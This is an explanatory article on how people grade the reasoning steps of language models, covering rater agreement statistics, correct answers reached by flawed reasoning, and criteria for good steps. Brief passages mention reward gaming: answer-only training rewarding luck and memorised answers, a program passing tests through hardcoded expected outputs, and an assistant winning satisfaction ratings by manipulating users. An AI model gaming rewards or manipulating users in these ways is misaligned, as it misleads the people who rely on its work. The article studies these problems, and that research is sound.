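# Human grading of the intermediate reasoning steps of language models

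## What does it mean to grade a reasoning step, and how is agreement between graders measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working before they give an answer. The reasoning trace is all the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, including any steps it shows to the reader. To grade a trace, people first divide it into steps. A step is the unit that receives its own grade, whether that is a line, a sentence or a numbered paragraph. The grader labels each step, in the simplest scheme as "correct" or "wrong". Because people misread things and judge by different standards, research teams usually ask two or more graders to label some of the same steps independently, and report how far the graders agreed.

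Take an invented example. Adult tickets cost $8 and child tickets cost $5. Two adults and three children pay with a $50 note. How much change do they get? A model writes:

1. Two adult tickets cost 2 × 8 = 16 dollars.
2. Three child tickets cost 3 × 5 = 18 dollars.
3. Together the tickets cost 16 + 18 = 31 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 31 = 19 dollars.

The final answer, 19 dollars, is right. Someone who grades only the answer compares it with the reference answer (the one known to be correct) and gives full marks, which raises answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer matches the reference. Someone who grades the steps notices that 3 × 5 is 15 and 16 + 18 is 34, so the solution contains two mistakes, which happen to cancel. Step 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that contains a mistake.

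A solution can also have mostly correct steps and a wrong answer. If steps 2 and 3 were corrected but the model wrote 50 − 31 = 29 in the last line, three of the four steps would be right and the answer would score zero.

Cancelling mistakes also occur outside toy examples. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. Checking the answers was straightforward, but finding the errors took subject knowledge and a close reading of the whole trace, which is why step grades are expensive.

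"Correct" is ambiguous, since a step can be true but irrelevant, or follow logically from a false fact. Measuring agreement, however, only requires graders to choose from the same fixed list of labels.

### Who wants step grades

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing models. Builders of reasoning benchmarks want human labels on individual steps because they need an answer key for the reasoning. The test set of *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, has human labels on 2,044 steps from 437 traces.

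People who train models can also use step labels to build a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, and then use its scores to improve another model. The best-known set of these labels is PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on steps in competition mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues cite the work behind it as evidence that step labels are a stronger training signal than labels on final answers.

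Then there are readers who have to rely on the reasoning itself. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, list debugging, education and agents that use tools as cases where one bad step can do damage even though the answer came out right. A child who learns from the trace above that three fives are eighteen is not helped by the correct change. (Whether a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer, its causal faithfulness, is a separate matter: a step can be flawless and have played no part.)

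These users can tolerate different kinds of grading error. Someone who trains a model on hundreds of thousands of labels can tolerate a fair amount of random error, because much of it averages out, but the model will learn any mistake that all the graders share. A reader who depends on one trace needs the grades on that trace to be right.

### Agreement between graders and correctness of the grade

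A grade is reliable if another rater with the same instructions would give the same one, which is separate from whether the grade is correct. Statisticians usually call the correctness of a grade its "validity", but the word is awkward here because people who study reasoning traces also use it for whether a step follows from the steps before it.

Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, explains reliability with thermometers. A mercury thermometer whose readings repeat to within 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings repeat to within 0.4°C. If the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, it would be just as reliable, but every reading would be wrong.

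Graders can similarly make the same mistakes as one another. If two people skim the ticket problem, see that 19 is right, and pass all four steps, they agree perfectly but both miss two errors. Graders can also agree on a wrong grade because they trust the same faulty answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions, and found 16 where the official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

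Grading instructions are a subtler source of shared error. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle familiar-looking puzzles, instructs graders who are unsure to lean towards marking an error if a step looks questionable or poorly justified. Yeadon and colleagues use the opposite rule and do not count a plausible claim as false merely because the model left out the justification. Each rule should raise agreement among the people who follow it, since it settles doubtful cases in advance. But the two teams could then unanimously give opposite grades to the same thinly argued step. At most one grade can be right, and measuring agreement within each team would not show which.

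Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject, compares graders who agree on a wrong label to two witnesses who share a prejudice. It treats reliability as necessary for correctness but not a guarantee of it. Low agreement shows that either some of the raters are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material.

When each step has one true answer and only two possible labels, every disagreement between two raters contains exactly one wrong grade. If they disagree on 10 steps out of 100, at least 10 of their 200 grades are wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. It could be far lower, because both raters could be wrong on any number of the 90 steps where they agree.

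Adjudication, in which a further rater or a discussion settles a disagreement, does not remove this problem. In *GRACE*, two annotators label every step independently, and a more experienced annotator reviews any conflict and decides after talking to both. The adjudicator sees only disagreements, so an error that both annotators made goes uncorrected.

### Percent agreement and why it misleads

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. With three or more raters, researchers often compute it for each pair and take the average. The three human graders in *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed pairwise on 90%, 93% and 89% of their labels, an average of 90.7%, which the paper calls high consistency.

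Raters will agree on some steps by chance. Two people who label steps at random will agree on about half of them if there are two equally likely labels, and about a third if there are three. Percent agreement therefore tends to be higher for coarse questions than for fine ones, regardless of the raters' skill. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators agreed pairwise 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error. Agreement dropped partly because the second question is harder and partly because a long solution has more steps to choose from.

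Free agreement also grows when one label is much more common than the other, and for step grading this matters more. Most steps that models write are correct. Even on the physics questions, 130 of the 237 solutions had no error at all. Random guessing would have matched a given step about 15% of the time in that study, which suggests six or seven steps in a typical solution, so first errors were perhaps one step in fifteen. (Later steps built on a mistake would add to the count of bad ones.)

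Suppose that 10 steps in 100 are wrong. If one rater marks only those ten as wrong and the other marks every step "correct" without reading it, they agree on 90% of the steps.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It measures how much two raters agreed beyond what chance would give, as a share of the most they could have:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement as a fraction, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. $P_e$ is the share of steps that rater A called correct times the share that rater B called correct, plus the same product for "wrong". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. For the rater who marks everything "correct", $P_e$ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as $P_o$, so kappa is zero.

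Two made-up samples of 100 steps show how far kappa and percent agreement can come apart. In the lopsided sample most of the steps are fine:

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 steps. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

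In the balanced sample about half the steps are wrong:

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters again agree on 90 steps. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The difference between the two samples matters in practice because people pay for step grading mainly to find the bad steps. Of the steps that rater A called wrong, rater B agreed on 45 out of 50 in the balanced sample but only 5 out of 10 in the lopsided one, no better than a coin flip. The grades in the lopsided sample are therefore of little use for finding bad steps, even though the raters agreed on 90% of all steps.

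Artstein and Poesio give a more extreme example in their survey. If 95% of items carry one label, two raters would agree by chance on 90.5% of them, so raters who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

### What happens with real labels

Published agreement figures vary widely. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) had two language models label the same AI agent traces. The models agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 50%, as in the balanced sample.

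Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, report slightly higher percent agreement, 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.067. They used a language model to tag passages in the traces of scientific agents as hypotheses, tests, evidence and other categories, and to draw links between them. Three domain experts then reviewed a sample of 25 traces, judged whether the tags and links were right, and labelled nearly all of them "correct". The experts were checking a model's annotations rather than judging whether the agent reasoned well, but agreement is calculated the same way in both cases.

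One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 tags but had a kappa of −0.006. They disagreed on about five tags, and the negative kappa implies that they never rejected the same tag, since one joint rejection would have made it clearly positive.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the skewed labels and prefer the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is 0.853. They are right about the cause, but with two labels the adjusted kappa is just twice the percent agreement minus one, so it cannot distinguish the lopsided sample from the balanced one (it is 0.80 for both). The adjusted kappa confirms that the experts rarely disagreed, which the 92.6% agreement had already shown. It is still unclear whether they would catch the same bad annotations, probably because the sample had too few bad ones to tell.

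Kappa also has faults. Its correction for chance assumes that raters assign labels at random in fixed proportions, which is not how people grade arithmetic. When errors are rare, a single disagreement changes kappa a lot. Suppose two raters both pass 98 of 100 steps, both reject one, and disagree on the last. They agree on 99% of the steps, but kappa is 0.66.

Kappa also depends on the choice of sample. A university teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, advises anyone planning a reliability study to balance positive and negative cases, since imbalance lowers kappa even when percent agreement stays the same. A benchmark with many faulty traces can therefore show a higher kappa than one built from ordinary model output, even when the same graders work equally well on both. This makes kappas from different studies only roughly comparable.

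### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from a pool of all raters' labels. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

Alpha has practical advantages over kappa. It works with any number of raters, while Cohen's kappa works with only two. It also allows for missing grades, which matters because experts seldom have time to grade everything. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists graded only 174 of the 237 solutions. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. If graders score a proof out of 7, it can count scores of 0 and 7 as a more serious disagreement than scores of 6 and 7.

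For two raters and plain labels, alpha and kappa are usually close. The two samples above give alphas of 0.45 and 0.80. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha pools the raters' labels while kappa counts each rater's labels separately, so the two measures diverge when one rater is stricter than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, is therefore not quite right to call them mathematically equivalent in this case.

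### "Moderate", "substantial", "almost perfect"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the bands from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered no evidence for these cut-offs, and James notes that they are not universally accepted.

*Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a medical test, describes a stricter scheme by McHugh, in which a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak", 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate" and 0.80 to 0.90 "strong". Under this scheme, the lopsided sample's 0.44 is weak rather than moderate, and the 0.75 that *GRACE* reports for agreement on the type of error in a step is moderate rather than substantial.

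The words also give no indication of how little data a number can be based on. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.15 to 0.75 in the lopsided sample, where kappa is 0.44, and about 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced sample, where it is 0.80. Both intervals are probably too narrow for real traces, because steps from the same trace tend to be right or wrong together and so provide less information than the same number of independent items.

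*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports kappas of 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813 for its three pairs of annotators and describes the average, 0.819, as almost perfect agreement. The figure is encouraging, but it rests on ten reasoning chains from a single model. Counts of the steps marked wrong by both annotators in a pair, by one, or by neither would be more informative than the label "almost perfect".

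## Why is a correct final answer a poor guide to the reasoning behind it?

Paying people to grade steps is useful because a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. This can happen in several ways, and training that rewards only answers does little to discourage them. Still, a right answer often does come from right reasoning, and a wrong answer nearly always means that the model made a mistake somewhere.

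### How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

Mistakes can cancel out, as they did in the ticket problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, and the model had to work out how far short he falls. The sales add up to 65, so he is 55 short. The model added them up to 55, subtracted that from 120 to get 65, mistook the 65 for the number of crates sold, and subtracted again to get 55. If it had added correctly, it would have answered 65, which is wrong.

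A model can also guess. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, put a set of hard questions to leading models of the time. One question asks how many pairs of positive real numbers $(a, b)$ satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

The correct answer is one pair, $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. That no other pair works can be proved with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Claude 4 Sonnet instead found the pair by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and claimed there were no others. The claim was right, but testing a few of infinitely many candidates doesn't prove it.

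Guesses succeed more often when there are few plausible answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's solution to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and weighs too much or too little, and the model has to work out how many weighings on a balance it takes to find it. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so its deductions from the tilt are invalid. It still gives the correct answer, two. Most wrong methods would also have produced a small whole number. Yeadon and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their physics set to make lucky guesses rarer.

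Models may also have memorised the answer, since published problems and their solutions can end up in training text. Mang and colleagues looked for signs of this in a version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, that they had trained further on final answers alone. They made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. For one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, they included the correct answer, 809, along with 807, 808 and 810. This suggests that the model had not simply memorised the answer but had some way to reach it without the working it normally writes out.

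Models sometimes jump to a correct expression or answer that nothing before it justifies, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step". In one of their examples, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which is correct. Uesato and colleagues reported a similar case three years earlier, in a problem about a leaking boat. The model calculates that the boat has taken on 1.6 litres of water, repeats that figure in a full sentence, and then gives the correct final answer of 16.

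Mang and colleagues suspect that models often fill the gap in their reasoning with a remembered answer. The right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning led to a right answer. They concede that this is only a correlation. The same pattern would appear if the answers to these problems were easy to reach by any shortcut, including ones that don't rely on memory.

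Four PhD students with mathematical training also checked the small model's solutions by hand. They judged that 152 of 403 right answers (38%) had flawed reasoning behind them. In a breakdown of 131 faults by type, the largest group (34) was operations whose conditions the model never checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were rules the model inferred from a few cases, and 18 were unproved assumptions. These three types, which are gaps in an argument rather than false statements, make up more than half of the faults. The others include 22 numerical coincidences and 21 miracle steps.

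Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing justification as an error, so they would have passed many of these. They do count a false statement that the model later corrects, whereas Mang and colleagues instructed their automated judge to ignore such statements. The two teams' error rates are therefore not comparable.

### Training on answers and training on steps

Research on the gap between answers and reasoning largely starts with Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They defined the trace error rate as the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. They excluded wrong answers because anyone with an answer key can filter those out, but the key can't catch flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

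To measure the rate, they gave people the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. To qualify as graders, candidates had to find the mistake in at least three of four test solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. Only 21 of 91 passed. The team then collected labels, with duplicate ratings, on 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models.

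Their main result is a trace error rate of 3.4%, down from 14.0%, the best figure in earlier work. The 14.0% came from a different model, Google's PaLM, so the training method is not the only difference between the two results.

Comparisons between versions of the researchers' own model are more informative. One version learned from answers alone. It wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer. Another version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each version made 96 attempts at a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) chose the attempt that counted.

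| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace error rate | If both raters must see an error | If one rater is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Human solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Answers alone | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Human solutions | reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Best model | reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

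(The best model learned from human solutions and then from a reward model's scores. In their conclusion, Uesato and colleagues credit the 3.4% to a different model, which their results table puts at 3.5%. Nothing hangs on it.)

Models trained only on final answers get nearly as many answers right as models trained on human solutions, but their reasoning steps are much worse. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and correctly answered 12. The arithmetic is right, and nothing in the training penalised the false statement.

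The trace error rates in the table are averages of the last two columns, which are far apart. For the model trained on answers alone, both raters found an error in 7.9% of traces and at least one did in 31.7%, so they agreed on only a quarter of the traces that either of them faulted. For the best model, the raters never faulted the same trace, so its 3.4% is the average of 0% and about 7%.

Human solutions beat answers alone under either rule, so the finding about training is sturdier than any of the individual rates. (In the lower rows, though, the traces that both raters faulted number only a handful.)

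Some of the reported errors were surely the raters' mistakes. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions with right answers and supposedly wrong steps. They would call one of the five correct, because the annotator had objected to a blank line before the final answer. An annotator seems to have objected to another because the model's calculator tool returned 6.00000000000001 instead of 6. But requiring both raters to see an error will miss subtle ones that only the more careful rater noticed.

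Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole trace with a right answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.34. In the labels collected for training, they agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while errors behind a right answer are more subtle. That is plausible, but rare errors also lower kappa, as in the lopsided sample above, and the 0.915 is higher because four annotators who had agreed least with the others were removed.

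One surprising result complicates the case against using final answers. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. When they rewarded the answer-trained language model with these scores instead of with the answers themselves, its trace error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. This is probably because a reward model can recognise a sensible step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to problems where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

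### How answer-only training rewards luck

Ye and colleagues put the problem with answer-only training into a short formula. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attempts with valid reasoning and $\epsilon$ the chance that an attempt with invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, and valid reasoning always gets there, the average reward is

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

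Suppose a model reasons soundly on a fraction $\alpha$ of problems and gets all of those right, and reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the rest. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is $\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\epsilon$. Training can raise this average by improving the reasoning or by making flawed reasoning more likely to end in the correct answer, for instance through memorised answers. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the average reward is 0.55, and one eleventh of it comes from solutions that a teacher would reject.

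Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the correct answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another small model. They used Claude as the judge rather than a person, and language models can be harsher than people. Of the 403 solutions that the PhD students checked, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 46%, while the students flagged 38%.

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a right answer by luck. Mang and colleagues trained a small model on answers alone and gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. It found the right answer at least once for 58% of the problems, but only 27% when Gemini also had to approve the reasoning. When they trained the same base model on scores from problem-specific marking schemes, the figure with approved reasoning rose to 63%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang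 and colleagues attribute the increase in slips to longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

### Two error rates from the same 24 traces

Those are small or old models. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models when they collected the solutions in 2026. The 237 physics solutions divide up as follows:

| | No error in the reasoning | Error in the reasoning | Total |
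|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 130 | 107 | 237 |

People often confuse two percentages from this table. Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) had an error in the reasoning behind them. This is the trace error rate, and it matters to someone who has checked the answer and wonders whether to trust the reasoning. Of the 107 flawed traces, 24 (22%) had a right answer. This is the share of flawed traces that someone would miss if they looked for bad reasoning by checking answers. Both percentages rest on the same 24 traces and are uncertain. Even if all the solutions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16% would run from about 11% to 22%.

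The 22% corresponds to $\epsilon$ in the formula, while the 16% depends on both $\epsilon$ and how often the model reasons correctly. If $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.22, a model that reasons correctly on 90% of the questions would reach only about 2% of its right answers through flawed reasoning, compared with almost half for a model that reasons correctly on 20%.

Differences in problem difficulty probably explain much of the spread in published rates. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with human step labels, the share of correct answers that have flawed reasoning rises from 3.5% on the easiest problems to 51.8% on the hardest. The figure for *GRACE* is 49.5%. A model's trace error rate on one set of questions therefore does not carry over to easier or harder ones.

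The choice of questions can also exaggerate how often correct answers follow from flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues report flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. But they had picked the 32 questions because their small model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered them correctly. They also note that o4-mini tends to leave steps out, which makes its reasoning hard to judge.

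### How many of the errors matter?

The strongest reason to trust right answers comes from a closer look at the 24 physics traces. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by what the error did to the argument:

| What the error did | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model repaired it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 |
| It concerned a side claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| It was a numerical or algebraic slip that left the result unchanged | 7 |
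| It undermined the argument for the answer | 2 |

In one of the repaired cases, the model wrote that a matrix had rank one, calculated the true rank several steps later, and used the correct value from then on. In one of the side claims, it described the phase of a wave incorrectly, but the question asked only for the amplitude. Both solutions still gave the correct answer and a sound argument for it.

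In both serious failures, faulty reasoning happened to produce the correct answer. One question asked, in part, whether a particular property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude of a vibration, while the question was about the frequency. The other question asked how many values in a list are below 14. The model said that two of them were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still correct because both values are below 14.

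Two traces out of 154 is 1.3%, so on this evidence, a right answer from a frontier model is a very good sign that its main argument is sound, even on hard physics problems.

Readers may disagree about whether the seven slips that left the result unchanged are serious failures. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a derivation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so it canceled out when the model multiplied the halves together. Anyone who rejects the solution to the bread problem should probably reject this one too. If all seven count, the number of serious failures rises from two to nine, or 6% of the right answers.

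The labels are also shaky, and the ones that matter most here were the hardest to settle. The lead author adjudicated a label in 16 of the 24 traces, compared with only 26 of the other 213, without knowing whether people or language models had proposed which label. The true number of right answers with flawed reasoning could be lower than 24, particularly since the main source of disagreement in the pilot study was how to treat exploratory reasoning. It could also be higher, because the people who set the labels had the reference answers and may have been less suspicious of solutions that matched them.

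Studies of longer traces also suggest that many wrong steps are harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps depend on which in traces from three reasoning models, which write at length, try out approaches and backtrack. In the mathematics and science traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. A language model judged whether each step was correct, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The overall pattern makes sense, though, because when a model abandons a bad idea, the wrong steps stay in the trace.

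Length is another problem for the trace error rate, because a single wrong step makes a trace count as flawed. The solutions that Uesato and colleagues labelled for training averaged about six steps. One of the models in *ReasoningFlow* averaged 456 steps on AIME problems, though Lee and colleagues divided the text into smaller steps. If every step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 6% of the six-step solutions would contain an error, compared with 99% of the 456-step ones. For long traces, the rate is not very informative unless graders also record whether the answer depends on the error.

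Checking the final answer is a rather good test for flawed reasoning overall. On the physics set, it catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces and flags no clean ones. Yeadon and colleagues also had eight language models look for errors without the reference answer, and none balanced catching flawed traces and sparing clean ones as well. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps in a set of solutions to competition mathematics problems. But checking the answer cannot find any of the 24 flawed traces with right answers, or show where the other 83 went wrong.

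### When the answer is enough

Uesato and colleagues sensibly suggest judging by outcomes when they can be measured reliably and completely. Their example is computer chip layout. An engineer can measure the power consumption and area of a finished design, and if those are what matter, how the designer arrived at it makes no difference. The same is true of any answer that a user can check quickly, provided the user has no further use for the reasoning.

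The rule's requirement that something be "complete" is the hardest to meet. Mang and colleagues point out that a program can pass its tests because someone wrote the expected outputs into the code. Such a program will fail on every other input.

Answer keys can also be wrong, as some of the official physics answers were, or leave out defensible answers. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on metal fatigue because its official answer assumed a limit of 10 million load cycles, when 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that reasoned soundly from 1 million would have lost the mark.

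Teaching is the clearest case where a correct answer is not enough. Even harmless errors matter there, because a student might learn a false side claim about waves. For a physics teacher, the relevant figure is therefore closer to 24 in 154 than to 2 in 154.

A scientist who only wants a number, and can confirm it by experiment, can treat the model as the chip designer does. But researchers often want to reuse an argument on a new problem, and one that reached the right answer by luck may fail there. The model that treated 11.79 and 11.85 as equal got the right count below 14, but it would have got the wrong count with a cut-off of 11.8.

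Answer accuracy may also be a better guide to reasoning in mathematics and physics than in other fields. Wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to a wrong answer, and Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker elsewhere. For instance, an assistant could get high satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

People use models mainly for questions they cannot already answer, so there is often no answer key. The encouraging physics results for right answers depend on someone first setting aside the 83 wrong ones. Without a key, a reader faces all 237 solutions, of which 107 (45%) contain an error, and has to judge each answer by its reasoning.

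## What makes a step good?

Research teams have given raters many lists of criteria for judging a step, but most draw on the same six. The examples below come from the ticket problem, in which a group buys two adult tickets at $8 each and three child tickets at $5 each, and pays with a $50 note.

| Criterion | Meaning | A step that passes | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The step follows from the question and the steps before it | "Three child tickets cost 3 × 5 = 15 dollars" | "Three child tickets cost 3 × 5 = 18 dollars" |
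| Grounding | A given source or established knowledge supports the facts in the step | "An adult ticket costs 8 dollars" | "An adult ticket costs 9 dollars" |
| Relevance | The step bears on the question asked | "They pay with a 50-dollar note" | "Five adult tickets would cost 40 dollars" |
| Progress | The step brings the solution closer to the answer | "All the tickets together cost 31 dollars" | "Now let us think about the change" |
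| Coherence | The question or an earlier step supplies everything the step relies on | "Subtract the 31 dollars from 50", after a step that works out the 31 | The same sentence as the first line of the solution |
| No redundancy | The solution would lose something without the step | "All the tickets together cost 31 dollars" | "So, again, the total is 31 dollars" |

Relevance and progress are easy to confuse. A model that tries a sensible method and then abandons it has written relevant steps that made no progress. A grader can often judge a step's relevance immediately, but may have to read the rest of the trace to tell whether the step made progress.

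### Passing on one criterion and failing on another

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an example solution with three kinds of fault. In the problem, concert tickets cost $40 each. Mr Doe buys 10, and Mr Benson buys 12 with 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The problem asks how much Mr Benson pays. The solution first calculates that Mr Doe paid $400, which is true but irrelevant. It later contradicts itself by giving the discount as $2 per ticket and then as $0.02 per ticket. The next line, 480 − 2 × 2 = 478, has an arithmetic error, but the last line gives the correct answer, $476. A grader who could only write "correct" or "wrong" would mark the line about Mr Doe "correct" and mark both the contradiction and the arithmetic error "wrong".

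A step can also be valid but rely on a false claim. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes a model that gives Einstein's year of birth as 1789 when its source has 1879. If the model then concluded that Einstein turned 116 in 1905, the age would be wrong even though the subtraction was valid.

A step can be valid without being coherent. If someone shuffles the lines of a sound solution, each line may still follow from the question, but some will use numbers that have not appeared yet.

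Steps that are useful but invalid cause the most trouble, because researchers have used usefulness as a substitute for validity. To estimate how useful a step is, they have a model continue from it many times and count how often the model reaches the right answer. This requires an answer key but no human graders. It works as a test of validity only if useful steps are mostly valid, and the bread problem shows how a wrong step can lead to a right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that a reward model trained to accept only steps that were both valid and useful did substantially better than models trained on either criterion alone.

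### How many questions to ask about each step

Raters can answer a long list of questions about every step. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) took this approach at Meta in *ROSCOE*, because they needed human judgments to test their automatic scores for reasoning. They listed nine types of error: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic. Five expert raters answered yes or no for each type at each step, and also scored the whole solution from 1 to 5 for quality and coherence. They took just over two and a half minutes per solution. Anonymous crowd workers had done the task poorly, even when paid more than $30 an hour.

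The raters judged 965 solutions from five datasets. The most common fault by far was a missing step, found in 396 solutions (41%), while only 10 had an arithmetic error. The solutions came from models of the GPT-3 era, so the rates are out of date. But missing steps are a problem for any scheme that labels steps one at a time, because there is no step to label. Golovneva and colleagues put the question about missing steps on the form for each step, although its wording is about the whole response.

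A long list of error types also creates borderline cases. In one of their examples of a commonsense error, two children need 10 nappy changes a day and Jordan's wife does half of them. The model works out that she does 5, then adds 5 to 10 and concludes that Jordan does 15. Many people would call that a mistake in logic. On the same set of school mathematics problems, the raters found commonsense errors in 58 of 200 solutions and arithmetic errors in 7. Some of that difference probably depends on where the boundary between error types lies.

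For PRM800K, OpenAI asked graders to label each step as positive, negative or neutral. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) defines these labels in two ways that do not match.

| Label | Main text | Appendix on labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct and reasonable | Meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress |
| Neutral | Ambiguous, for instance subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid | Appropriate, reasonable and correct, with only easily checked calculations |
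| Negative | Incorrect or unreasonable | Everything else |

Under the main text, a correct and reasonable step that makes no progress is positive, and so is a correct step with a calculation too long to check easily. Under the appendix, the first is neutral and the second is negative. The appendix is probably closer to what the raters did, since it summarises their instructions. Lightman and colleagues included a neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat doubtful steps. When they used their reward model to pick out good solutions, counting neutral as positive worked best.

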